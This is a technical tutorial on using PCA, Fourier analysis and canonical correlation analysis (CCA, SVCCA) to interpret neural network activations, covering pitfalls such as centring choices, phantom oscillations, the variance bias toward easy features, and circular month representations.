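| Preparation | Shares of components 1, 2 and 3 | Plot of components 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All eight inputs | 90%, 5%, 5% | Two columns |
| Even inputs only | 50%, 50%, 0% | Four points on a circle |
| Even inputs only, without centring | 90%, 5%, 5% | One column |
| One average for even inputs, one for odd | 100%, 0%, 0% | Two points |
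| Each coordinate rescaled to variance 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | Depends on the software |

With only even inputs, the first coordinate is always 3, so centring removes it and leaves only the circle in the plot. Without centring, this constant accounts for 90% of the total, which is now a sum of squares rather than a variance, even though it doesn't distinguish between inputs. Averaging activations within each class removes all variation within the class, which here includes the circle. Averaging the activations for n and n + 4 would also remove the circle, because they lie on opposite sides of it.

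### Effective dimension and tied components

The participation ratio summarizes a whole list of variances in one number. If λ_i is the variance along component i, then

PR = (Σ_i λ_i)² / Σ_i λ_i²

When k components have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is k. For the circle alone it is 2, and for all three coordinates it is 10² / (9² + 0.5² + 0.5²) = 1.23. Adding the odd–even coordinate to the circle therefore lowers the measured dimension, even though the layer now varies in three directions instead of two. The ratio measures how evenly the variance is spread, so a low value doesn't mean that the network represents only one or two features.

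The circle also shows what happens when components tie. In its plane, the variance along a direction at angle θ is

0.5 cos²θ + 0.5 sin²θ = 0.5

for every θ. PCA has no reason to prefer the cosine and sine axes to any other perpendicular pair, so the software returns whichever pair its arithmetic happens to produce. In real data, noise might make the two variances 0.51 and 0.49. The axes then look definite, but a new sample could turn them by any amount. It makes sense to interpret the plane of components 2 and 3, and little sense to give each of them its own meaning. If a layer contains two circles with the same variance, PCA can mix all four axes, and a plot of two of them may show neither circle. The Fourier transform can separate the circles if they have different frequencies, because it uses the order of the inputs.

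Factor analysis, a relative of PCA, has this freedom even when the variances differ. It models an activation as W z plus independent noise in each coordinate, where z holds a few hidden factors. Replacing W with WQ, for any rotation Q, leaves WWᵀ, and hence the fit, unchanged. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, therefore treat the subspace that W spans as the meaningful object, rather than W's individual columns.

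### Prompts, positions and outsized coordinates

The choice of prompts for a language model matters in the same way as the choice of even or odd inputs for the toy layer. A component can only reflect something that varies in the sample. If every prompt is in English, no component will separate English from French, even if the model represents the difference clearly. If half the prompts are computer code, the first component will probably separate code from prose, regardless of what the researcher hoped to study.

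The positions in the input from which activations are sampled also affect the results. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) recorded activations from the image network InceptionV1 on a million photographs. They took each vector from a random place in the image, because sampling only the centre would have over-represented whatever photographers tend to put there. Similarly, in text, sampling every token gives a lot of weight to commas and common words, while sampling only the last token of each prompt favours information the model uses for its next prediction.

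Averaging activations over many sentences that mention the same month, for example, removes much of this unrelated variation. But it leaves only twelve points, which can vary in at most 11 directions after centring. The top two components therefore account for at least 2/11, or 18%, of the variance even if the months have no structure.

Many language models also have a few residual-stream coordinates whose values are hundreds of times larger than the rest, often at the first token of a text. Suppose we record 1,000 token vectors in which 999 coordinates have variance 1, and one other is zero except at the first token, where it is 1,000. That coordinate then has a variance of 999. The first component will point almost exactly along it and account for half the total variance, and a plot will show one distant point and a small cluster of all the others. Leaving out the first token solves the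 problem in this case.

Rescaling every coordinate to variance 1 also reduces the outlier's influence, but it gives low-variance coordinates as much weight as high-variance ones. The result then depends on the choice of coordinate axes, which is arbitrary in the residual stream.

### Reading and steering with a component

In small networks, a plot of two components is sometimes enough to reveal a striking pattern. In *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022), Ziming Liu and colleagues plotted the top two components of a small transformer's number embeddings as it learned modular addition. The numbers formed an ordered arrangement around a circle at about the time the network began to generalize. As the Clock and Pizza networks showed, such a circle is compatible with more than one algorithm. (Even activations with no circular task behind them can give wave-shaped components.)

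In language models, researchers more often want a single direction w for a concept or trait. The dot product h·w then measures how strongly an activation h expresses the trait, and adding αw to h should make the model express it more. The simplest way to find w with PCA is to take the first component of activations from texts that express the trait. Linear artificial tomography (LAT), which Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies PCA to differences between pairs of activations. If a pair comes from an honest and a dishonest answer to the same question, subtracting one activation from the other cancels much of what they share. The order of subtraction has to vary across pairs, because if every difference ran from dishonest to honest, centring would subtract the direction the researcher wants.

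*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested PCA directions on 500 concepts in two Gemma-2 models. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of which expressed it. The paper compared PCA with other methods, including the difference in means, which is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. Another was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns many more directions than the layer has coordinates and rebuilds each activation from only a few of them.

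The detection score is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so random guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The harmonic mean of these ratings is low if any one rating is low.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
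| Asking a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

PCA detects concepts better than chance, which Wu and colleagues consider impressive for a method without labels. But a classifier that counts words and doesn't use the activations scores 0.914. PCA also ranks near the bottom in steering, just ahead of the probe. Since the probe is excellent at detection, a direction that detects a concept well can still be poor for steering the model to produce it.

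One likely reason for PCA's weakness is the centring step. The PCA in the table used only texts with the concept and subtracted their mean, which removes what they all share and leaves their differences. This can't be the whole explanation, since adding texts without the concept made no significant difference. When the two groups are the same size and their means are a distance δ apart, the separation contributes δ²/4 to the variance along the line between the means. PCA makes that line the first component only if no other direction has more variance, and differences in topic, grammar and token type can easily produce more. The difference in means doesn't depend on which direction has the most variance, because it uses the labels.

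The weak results for SAEs are disputed. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) evaluated steering in the larger Gemma-2 model with data from Stack Exchange forums, and argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. If so, PCA may be further behind SAEs than the table suggests.

### When labels choose the components

PCA does better when a researcher uses labels to choose among its components. *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tests methods for finding the part of an activation vector that holds a particular variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. It uses activation patching, which replaces the values in that part with values from another question. Training with labels selects which features of each kind to swap. The table gives the percentage of patches that produced the predicted answer on ARC (Easy), a set of science questions, averaged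 over layers.

| Features | Gemma-2, answer | Gemma-2, position | Llama-3.1, answer | Llama-3.1, position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained for the variable | 88 | 76 | 88 | 74 |
| Original coordinates | 82 | 63 | 85 | 69 |
| Principal components | 78 | 64 | 84 | 72 |
| SAE features | 70 | 54 | 74 | 55 |

Principal components beat SAE features in all four columns, by 8 to 17 percentage points. But they do no better overall than the original coordinates, which suggests that most of the performance comes from using the labels and that rotating the space to follow its variance adds little. On two-digit addition, where the variable is whether to carry a one, principal components and SAE features are within one percentage point of each other in both models.

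These scores show that principal components can be useful building blocks, but not that the first few components match concepts, because the selection can skip components with high variance. Linear features of any kind may also be too limited for some variables. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entries to the same benchmark improved substantially by using non-linear methods.

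### Overlapping features

PCA may not recover a network's individual features, because principal components are always at right angles and the features may not be. Suppose two uncorrelated features each have variance 1 and lie along directions 60° apart. The first principal component lies halfway between them, 30° from each, and has variance 1 + cos 60° = 1.5. The second is perpendicular to the first and has variance 0.5. The first component measures the sum of the two features and the second measures their difference, up to scaling, so neither matches a single feature, although together they span the same plane as the features.

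Something similar may have happened when Dey and colleagues applied PCA to a bank of 28 artificial edge detectors that varied in frequency, angle and phase. With either three or six components, PCA recovered frequency and phase but missed angle. Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent directions that needn't be perpendicular, recovered all three. The usual software for ICA first reduces the data to its top principal components. With three components, the two methods therefore worked in the same subspace, and PCA missed angle because of the axes it chose there. The comparison is small, and the researchers judged success by looking at images generated along each axis, which they admit leaves room for confirmation bias.

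A harder problem is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition in which each feature's direction overlaps with at least one other, yet a decoder can still recover the features. A layer with 128 dimensions has at most 128 principal components, so PCA can't give each of a thousand features its own component. The components it finds may also be arbitrary. For example, if three unrelated features of equal variance lie in a plane at 120° to each other, the variance is the same in every direction in that plane, so PCA finds no preferred axis there.

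PCA can also rank a rare feature low, even if it has a large effect when it appears, because its rarity reduces its variance. A feature that is 1 on a share p of inputs and 0 on the rest has variance p(1 − p). At p = 1% that is 0.0099, about a twenty-fifth of the 0.25 for a feature present on half the inputs.

Superposition is less damaging to PCA when features are correlated, as words in real text are. Prieto and colleagues build on a classical result about linear autoencoders, networks that compress their input into m numbers and rebuild it using only linear steps. The best such network projects the data onto its first m principal components. If the features vary together in no more than m independent ways, this projection loses nothing, because each feature helps to rebuild those that tend to occur with it, as "December" does for "Christmas". But each component then describes what a group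 of words has in common, so labelling it with one of those words would be wrong for the others.

PCA also uses one set of directions for the whole activation space, but Barez and colleagues point out that much of the interesting information depends on region or context. Shafran and colleagues instead divide the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into as many as 32,000 regions, each with its own centre and ten directions of variation. In one Llama region, which covers films, the local directions separate genres, a distinction that would contribute almost nothing to the variance across a whole corpus.

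Moving an activation part of the way towards the centre of a region steers better than SAE features in most of the settings tested, often with about twice the score. The centre of a region is a mean, and the difference in means runs from one mean to another. The success of both methods hints that a concept's typical location may be more useful for steering than the direction in which its examples vary most.

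### Easy features take more variance

A separate difficulty is that networks often give different amounts of variance to features they rely on equally, as Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) show in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained a small network on lists of 32 binary digits to give two answers. The easy one was the value of a single digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The network learned both perfectly, and its last hidden layer had to supply one yes-or-no output for each.

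*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one only about 5%. A plot of the top two components shows two clusters that differ only in the easy feature. The network still gave the easy answer perfectly when the researchers kept only those two components, but its hard answer was no better than chance until they kept at least four. A researcher who saw only the plot would conclude that the network's computation was much simpler than it was.

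The network relied on the hard feature despite its small variance. Moving activations along that feature's direction reversed the hard answer on every input without changing the easy one, and the shift required was smaller than for the easy feature.

Part of the bias comes from the order of learning. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still accounted for more variance. The bias also comes partly from the hard feature being non-linear. A network can compute it from various intermediate patterns, which spread its variance over more directions. The gap disappeared when they trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance of every pattern in its four digits.

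Features present in 10% of the training data also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, though some of that gap arises because a feature present with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at 10% and 0.25 at 50%. In transformers that gave several answers in sequence, features for earlier answers tended to have more variance.

Which feature the bias favours depends on the architecture and the task. In an image network without residual connections, colour, the easiest property to learn, accounted for the most variance. In ResNets, which have these connections, shape accounted for the most, though it was the hardest to learn. In a different task with three objects per image, colour and texture accounted for more variance than shape in the ResNets. A researcher therefore can't correct for the bias with a fixed rule, such as giving extra weight to later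 components.

Keeping only a network's top components can also cause errors that appear only when the inputs change. Lampinen and colleagues cite work by Dan Friedman and colleagues (2023), who kept only the top components of the vectors that a transformer's attention heads compare. The simplified model stayed accurate on familiar inputs but failed on harder ones, probably because those depended on features with little variance. SAEs may also miss such features, because they are trained to reduce squared error, and large features contribute the most to it.

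## Why principal components so often look like circles and waves

PCA can miss structure that a network relies on, and it can also produce distinctive shapes from ordinary data. Plots of principal components tend to show circles, arches and waves whenever neighbouring inputs have similar activations and the similarity fades with distance. This happens because PCA is linked to the Fourier transform.

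### Similarity on a ring

Multiplying the centred activation matrix X_c = U S Vᵀ by its own transpose gives an n × n table of dot products between inputs:

G = X_c X_cᵀ = U S² Uᵀ

Entry (i, j) of G measures how similar the activations for inputs i and j are. The columns of U are the eigenvectors of G, and multiplying each one by its singular value gives the scores that researchers plot. The shape of a PCA plot therefore depends only on the similarities between inputs, not on which neurons produce them.

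Suppose the inputs lie on a ring and their similarity depends only on the distance around it. G is then circulant, like the shift matrices of modular addition, and its eigenvectors are Fourier waves. If C(j) is the similarity of two inputs that are j steps apart, the eigenvalue at frequency k is

λ_k = Σ_j C(j) cos(2πjk/n)

which is the discrete Fourier transform of the similarity. Frequencies k and n − k have the same eigenvalue, so the components come in pairs, a cosine and a sine with equal variance, and plotting one against the other gives points on a circle. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives the same link for physical systems that look alike at every point of a regular grid.

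Principal components can be waves even when each neuron only switches on and off. Suppose there are twelve neurons that respond to the months of the year. The first has activation 1 from January to June and 0 for the rest of the year, the second has activation 1 from February to July, and so on round the calendar. After centring, two months that are d months apart have similarity 3 − d. The eigenvalue for one cycle per year is 14.9 and occurs twice, and the eigenvalues sum to 36, so the first two components hold 83% of the variance. They place the months evenly on a circle.

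### Open lines and random walks

Historical years lie on a line with two ends. If the similarity between two years depends only on the distance between them, G is a Toeplitz matrix, which means each diagonal is constant, but the diagonals don't wrap around. Its eigenvectors are usually close to waves, and these can include half cycles because their values at the two ends don't have to match. If θ runs from 0 to π along the line, the first component looks like cos θ, which falls steadily from one end to the other, the second looks like cos 2θ, and the third looks like cos 3θ.

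Since cos 2θ = 2 cos²θ − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, which often looks like an arch or a horseshoe. Plotting the third against the first gives an S-shaped curve. Both are Lissajous curves, because their two coordinates oscillate at different frequencies.

A random walk is enough to produce principal components that look like circles and waves. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) analyzes a point that takes n random steps in a space with many more than n dimensions. Independent random steps in such a space are almost at right angles to one another, but the positions are similar because any two of them share all the steps up to the earlier one.

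Let D be the matrix that turns positions into steps by subtracting from each position the one before it. The similarity matrix of the steps is close to the identity, which makes the similarity matrix of the positions close to (DᵀD)⁻¹. Apart from one corner, DᵀD has 2 on its diagonal and −1 on either side, so it compares each value with its two neighbours. A slow wave is almost straight over three steps, and DᵀD reduces it nearly to zero. For a wave with k half cycles the eigenvalue is

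2(1 − cos(πk/n)) ≈ (πk/n)²

Taking the inverse turns the smallest eigenvalues into the largest, so component k has a variance proportional to 1/k². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is π²/6, and the share of variance is therefore

share(k) = 6/(π²k²)

A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions gave curves that matched the prediction closely.

| Component | Half-year neurons: cycles | Half-year neurons: share | Random walk: cycles | Random walk: share |
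|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 41.5% | 0.5 | 60.8% |
| 2 | 1 | 41.5% | 1 | 15.2% |
| 3 | 3 | 5.6% | 1.5 | 6.8% |
| 4 | 3 | 5.6% | 2 | 3.8% |

A researcher who didn't know the data came from a random walk might report that three quarters of its variance lies in a two-dimensional space, where it traces a clean arch. Both statements would be true, even though the walk has no preferred directions.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied how a network's weights change during training, which researchers often plot with PCA. They found that the variances of the principal components for ResNet-50, an image network, resembled those of a random walk with drift, meaning a walk with a constant push in one direction. Over a long walk, the first component captures the push and the other components behave as before. The same mathematics applies to activations recorded at successive training checkpoints,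 or across any ordered inputs whose activations change by unrelated steps.

A pull towards a fixed point weakens the effect. If each step also moves the point a fraction α of the way back to the origin, the components are still waves, but the slow ones have similar variances. With 1,000 steps and α = 0.1, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's formula puts the expected variances of all waves slower than about 17 cycles within a factor of two of one another. In a real sample, PCA would mix waves with such similar variances, blurring the curves. Clean arches therefore suggest that similarity extends across a large part of the range.

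### Smooth signals and small shifts

"Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis" (Shinn, 2023) studied the problem in brain recordings. It showed that signals produce oscillating components when they are smooth in time or space, or are shifted copies of one another, as Dyer and Kording explain in "Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best" (2023). The variance along those components is real, but the oscillations are "phantom" because they can appear even when no neuron goes through a repeating cycle.

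A short calculation shows why small shifts are enough. Suppose all neurons have the same bump-shaped response f(t), but some reach their peak slightly earlier than others. For a small delay ε,

f(t − ε) ≈ f(t) − ε f′(t) + ½ε² f″(t)

so every neuron's response is close to a mixture of the same three curves, and PCA finds components that resemble them. The bump f rises and falls once. Its slope f′ is positive and then negative, like a full wave, and f″ changes sign twice.

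Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, found this pattern in 832 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that were comparing two vibrations on a fingertip. They used a variant of PCA that separates activity related to the stimulus from activity related to the decision. Several of the decision components looked like derivatives of one another. They attributed this to slight differences in timing between neurons, so it would have been a mistake to describe each component as a separate stage of the decision.

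When the shifts cover a whole ring evenly, the principal components are exact sine waves. Each wave's variance is proportional to the original signal's Fourier power at that frequency, so the slowest wave doesn't always come first. In a blog post, Konstantin (2012) applied PCA to 1,000 randomly shifted copies of a single random signal and got sine waves with 4 and 7 cycles, the signal's strongest frequencies.

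Population geneticists faced the same question earlier, after Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues began mapping the principal components of human gene frequencies in the late 1970s and interpreted the gradients and waves as traces of particular migrations. In 2008, John Novembre and Matthew Stephens showed that PCA produces very similar waves whenever data vary gradually across space. The migrations may still have happened, but the maps are poor evidence for them. Frichot, Schoville and colleagues responded in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation* (2012) by building the expected similarity of nearby populations into the statistical model, so that PCA describes only the remaining variation.

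### The calendar in word counts

The same mathematics can explain patterns as well as cast doubt on them. In the activations of language models, the months form a circle and historical years form a curved line. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives both shapes from how often words occur near each other.

Their theory concerns word embeddings in the style of word2vec, an older method similar to GloVe. Let P_i be the frequency of word i, and P_ij the frequency with which words i and j occur close together. Training such embeddings is approximately the same as factorising the matrix

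M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

which is positive when two words occur together more often than chance and negative when they do so less often. The principal components of the embeddings are then the leading eigenvectors of M, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue's size.

The main assumption is that, for months, M_ij depends only on the time between them. January and February should occur together about as often, relative to their frequencies, as June and July. That makes the months' block of M circulant, and the embeddings are waves. In text from English Wikipedia, this held approximately, and co-occurrence fell off roughly exponentially with time. If the ring has length 2, so that σ = 0.5 means three months, and similarity decays as exp(−distance/σ), the predicted amplitude of the waves with n cycles per year is proportional to

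a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

With σ = 0.5, the circle traced once a year has about three times the variance of the one traced twice a year. A plot of the first two components therefore shows a circle, and adding the third bends it into a saddle shape. The formula for years is the same, except that other frequencies replace πn. These frequencies account for the two free ends and don't correspond to whole numbers of cycles.

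When σ is large, the variance a_n² falls as 1/n², as it does for a random walk. The two match because a random walk with a pull towards the origin produces an exponential similarity. The theory that the curves reflect a meaningful calendar and the theory that they are an artefact therefore predict the same curves in the same order, so we can't tell from a plot of the curves which theory is right.

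The better evidence for Karkada and colleagues' account is that it correctly predicted the relative amplitudes and the frequencies when they estimated σ from the text rather than from the embeddings. It got the absolute scale wrong because the real M has many negative eigenvalues, which the simple version of the theory rules out. The predicted curves also matched the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a transformer that the theory doesn't strictly cover.

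Departures from the curves are informative too. The year curve has kinks at the two world wars, where Wikipedia's heavy coverage makes certain years stand out. "May" lies off the circle in word embeddings because it is also a verb. In Gemma, after the prompt "The month of the year is", "May" moves back towards its place on the circle over successive layers. Tokenization causes a third departure. Gemma's tokenizer splits years into single digits, so 1735 and 1835 have similar activations for reasons unrelated to history.

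### Removing the months' link to each other

A simple reading of the theory is that the circle exists because months appear next to one another in lists and dates. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting P_ij equal to P_i P_j for every pair of months, as if months never attracted or avoided each other, while leaving their links to all other words intact. With embeddings of 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left "May" out of the PCA.)

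The information came from the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Thousands of words depend on the season like this, which gives M a few very large seasonal eigenvalues. Changing the 144 entries that link months to each other hardly affects these eigenvalues. If the embedding had as many dimensions as there are words, it could reproduce the edited entries and the circle would vanish. With fewer dimensions, it relies on the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, which restore the missing similarities.

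In a smaller test, ten seasonal words and the twelve months were enough for PCA to recover the order of the months. When the number words from "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words, the same procedure on the same months produced no ordered circle, so the calendar order does not come from PCA alone.

These experiments support the claim that the statistics of text are sufficient to produce the circle in word embeddings. A method that only matches word counts places the months on a ring, although the task never requires computing which month comes five months after November. Finding a ring in a language model is therefore little evidence that the model uses it for calendar arithmetic, and interventions are needed to test whether it does.

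### Chords and stars

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory from rings and grids to other symmetries. If a group of transformations leaves the co-occurrence statistics of a set of words unchanged, the words' embeddings consist of entries of that group's irreducible representations. For a ring, these entries are the Fourier waves.

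The new example is the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Transposition moves every chord by the same number of semitones, while inversion turns the scale upside down and swaps major with minor. A model of the chord statistics that is symmetric under transposition alone has 26 free parameters and an R² of 0.830. Requiring inversion symmetry as well leaves 19 parameters and lowers R² only to 0.822. The theory then predicts two interleaved circles, one of major and one of minor chords, and the predicted positions have an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the embeddings.

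The circles also appear in ChordBERT, a transformer trained on chord sequences, with a similarity of 0.91. This is weaker support because Storan and colleagues computed that prediction from the similarities between ChordBERT's own activations, without independently measuring its training data.

Earlier work had reported that language models arrange stars and other celestial objects on a sphere. The counterparts of waves on a sphere are spherical harmonics. These come in groups of 3, 5, 7 and so on, and only the first group forms an ordinary sphere. Storan and colleagues found the first three groups in order in five of the seven language models they examined. Embeddings made from four astronomy books matched the true positions in the sky less well, with an average cosine of 0.55, though the books contain only 131,000 tokens.

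### Telling the cases apart

Shuffling the labels is the usual first check. For the months, Storan and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.96 between predicted and actual positions, against 0.35 with shuffled labels. The shuffled figure is well above zero because the method rotates the prediction to fit. The gap between the two shows that not just any twelve points would fit this well. As with Fourier spikes, though, smoothness alone could still explain the result. A better null for testing that is a set of random smooth paths whose similarity fades with distance at the same rate as in the data.

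Changing the range of inputs is often more informative. Component k of a random walk has k half cycles over whatever range the researcher recorded, so doubling the range doubles its period, while a feature that repeats every ten numbers keeps the same period. Karkada and colleagues found that the shape of the curve of years hardly depended on the start and end years, as with a random walk, so the curve is not evidence of a historical cycle.

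A ring can also be told apart from a line without new data. On a ring, the leading components come in pairs with equal variance, whereas the first component of a random walk has four times the variance of the second. The step from the last input back to the first is another clue, as it was for Fourier spectra. In a random walk of twelve positions, the distance between the two ends is typically √11, or about 3.3, times a single step. This distance has to be measured in the full activation space, because a two-dimensional plot can make the ends look closer than they are.

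It also helps to check the order of the frequencies. Smoothness favours slow waves without skipping any, so a spectrum that skips most frequencies needs another explanation. The clock network uses only five of its 56 frequencies. None of the five is double another, even counting mirror images, so renumbering the inputs can't turn them into frequencies 1 to 5. The symmetry of modular addition makes waves likely in that network, but it doesn't explain why there are only five. This test doesn't work for shifted copies of one signal, which can favour any frequency the signal contains.

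Testing a linear probe on held-out inputs is a weaker check than it seems. Karkada and colleagues trained linear probes on the principal components for 60 years from 1900–2020 and tested them on 60 others. Such probes should succeed whenever the activations form a smooth curve, because most held-out years have close neighbours in the training set. According to their theory, the waves with up to m cycles on a finely divided ring are enough to recover the position with a squared error of at most 6/(π²m) of its variance, which is about 6% for m = 10. So a linear probe that recovers the date from a few components adds little to the finding that nearby dates have similar activations.

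A harder test is to hold out several neighbouring points. Suppose we fit the plane to the other nine months, leaving out June, July and August. If the activations lie on a flat circle of radius 1, July should fall at a distance of 1 from the centre. If each month just resembles its neighbours, the best guess for July is the midpoint of the straight line from May to September, which is 0.5 from the centre. The test can therefore distinguish a flat circle from a chain of neighbours, even if the chain forms a closed loop.

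*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), by Ouail Kitouni, Niklas Nolte and colleagues, trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons and neutrons. It found a helix in the leading components of the number embeddings and argued that the helix was not an artifact of PCA. A helix needs one component that changes steadily and two others that oscillate at the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart. Smoothness along an open line doesn't produce such a pair, because its components all have different frequencies. The first three components of a random walk do trace a twisted curve that could pass for a short helix, but the second has 2.25 times the variance of the third.

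The argument is therefore convincing to the extent that the helix makes several turns and keeps the same number of neutrons per turn when the range changes. A single turn over the whole range would be weak evidence. Even a helix that meets both conditions could come from the data, as the circle of months does, because nuclei with even numbers of neutrons tend to be more tightly bound than those with odd numbers. Showing that the network relies on the helix would require a substitution test like the one Kantamneni and Tegmark ran on GPT-J.

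An arch can still be informative, because the position of its turning point depends on when most of the change happened. In a random walk with steps of equal size, the second component turns around halfway through. If the steps are three times as long in the first half, it turns around a third of the way through instead. Some researchers conjecture, with only a partial proof, that when a network develops in stages, the turning point tends to mark the midpoint of that development and not of the training time. A turning point is stronger evidence of a transition if a measurement made without PCA, such as the loss on particular inputs, changes at the same time.

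## Canonical correlation analysis, SVCCA and PWCCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which the statistician Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936, compares two activation matrices, whereas the Fourier transform and PCA each describe one. The two matrices can come from different layers, different networks, or the same network at different points in training, as long as corresponding rows represent the same input.

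### Why neurons do not pair up

Two networks that start from different random weights are hard to compare neuron by neuron because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary, so neuron 17 in one need not resemble neuron 17 in the other. Matching each neuron to the most similar one in the other network would solve this if every neuron stood for one feature. However, Sankaran (2021), in *Measuring the Stability of Learned Features*, points out that networks usually spread a pattern over many neurons, so a neuron from one run may have no counterpart in the next.

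Suppose, for example, that network A has two neurons, and their centred activations on four inputs are the pairs (2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (−2, −1). In network B, the first neuron's activation is the sum of A's two activations and the second's is their difference, which gives (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). Both of A's neurons have a correlation of 0.95 with B's first neuron and only ±0.32 with its second. Any one-to-one matching therefore includes a poor pair, although we can calculate either network's activations exactly from the other's.

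CCA avoids this by comparing linear combinations of neurons. We can think of a neuron as a vector with one entry per input, and of a layer as the subspace that its neurons' vectors span. The neurons in A and B differ but span the same subspace.

### The calculation

Let X be an n × p activation matrix and Y an n × q one, both centred, with p no larger than q. CCA looks for weights w and v that make the combinations Xw and Yv as strongly correlated as possible:

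ρ₁ = max over w, v of wᵀC_XY v / √(wᵀC_X w · vᵀC_Y v)

Here C_X and C_Y are the covariance matrices of the two layers, and C_XY contains the covariances between neurons in one layer and neurons in the other. The combinations that maximise the correlation are the first pair of canonical variables. The next pair also maximises the correlation, but each new variable must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones from its own layer. This continues until there are p canonical correlations.

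There is no need to search for the pairs one at a time. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, set out the standard solution:

1. Whiten each matrix, by multiplying X by C_X^(−1/2) and Y by C_Y^(−1/2). Every direction in each layer then has variance 1.
2. Compute the covariances between the whitened layers, M = C_X^(−1/2) C_XY C_Y^(−1/2).
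3. Take the SVD of M. Its singular values are the canonical correlations, and its singular vectors give the weights.

This works because, after whitening, any weight vector of length 1 gives a combination with variance 1. The correlation is then uᵀMv, and the SVD finds the unit vectors u and v that maximise it. In the example, whitening turns B's four points into the corners of a square, and A's into the corners of a square of the same size standing on one corner. The SVD finds the rotation and reflection that map one square onto the other, so both canonical correlations are 1.

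*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, lists two standard ways to reduce the correlations to one score:

mean correlation = (1/p) Σ_i ρ_i

mean squared correlation = (1/p) Σ_i ρ_i²

Correlations of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 give 0.5 by the first formula and 0.36 by the second. The squared version is the share of the variance in whitened X that a linear regression on Y can predict.

### What the score ignores

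Replacing Y with YA, for any invertible matrix A, leaves every canonical correlation unchanged. For any weights v,

Yv = (YA)(A⁻¹v)

so every combination of the old columns is also a combination of the new ones, and the reverse holds too. CCA is choosing from the same set of candidates.

There is a good argument for this invariance. If the next layer multiplies Y by a weight matrix W, a network with activations YA and weights A⁻¹W would compute the same thing, since (YA)(A⁻¹W) = YW. A score that differed between these two networks would reflect a difference that has no effect on the output.

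A drawback of CCA is that it ignores how much variance lies along each direction. In the toy layer (3(−1)ⁿ, cos(2πn/8), sin(2πn/8)), the odd–even coordinate has 90% of the variance. Shrinking its factor from 3 to 0.03 reduces that share to less than 0.1%, but every canonical correlation with any other layer stays the same. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue that variance matters because networks trained from different random weights tend to have similar large principal components, and because gradient descent, at least in the linear case, learns first along the directions of largest variance. Yet CCA gives the same score whether two networks agree only in their large components or only in their small ones. In transformers trained to translate, Kornblith and colleagues also found consistent differences in scale between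 attention and MLP layers, which CCA can't detect.

CCA also misses nonlinear relations. If one layer holds a value distributed symmetrically around zero and another holds its square, their correlation is zero, although the first determines the second. For this reason, Umar and Laio (2026) avoid CCA-based scores in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* and compare which inputs are near neighbours in each network.

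### SVCCA

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) say in *SVCCA* that they were the first to use CCA to compare deep networks. They added a step before CCA, reducing each layer to its leading principal components, usually enough to explain 99% of the variance. The score is the mean of the resulting canonical correlations.

The extra step helps distinguish useful dimensions from noise, which they illustrate with three layers. Layer A has 50 dimensions. Layer B has 200, of which 50 match A and 150 are noise. Layer C also has 200, of which 50 match A and 150 hold other useful information. CCA gives 50 correlations of 1 both for A and B and for A and C. If the noise has little variance, truncation reduces B to its 50 shared dimensions but leaves C at 200.

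The 99% rule is ambiguous because the formula in the paper's appendix sums singular values, whereas variance is proportional to their squares. If the singular values are 10 and 1, the larger accounts for 91% of the sum but 99% of the variance. The formula therefore tends to keep more directions than a cut-off based on explained variance, so anyone comparing published SVCCA scores needs to know which was used.

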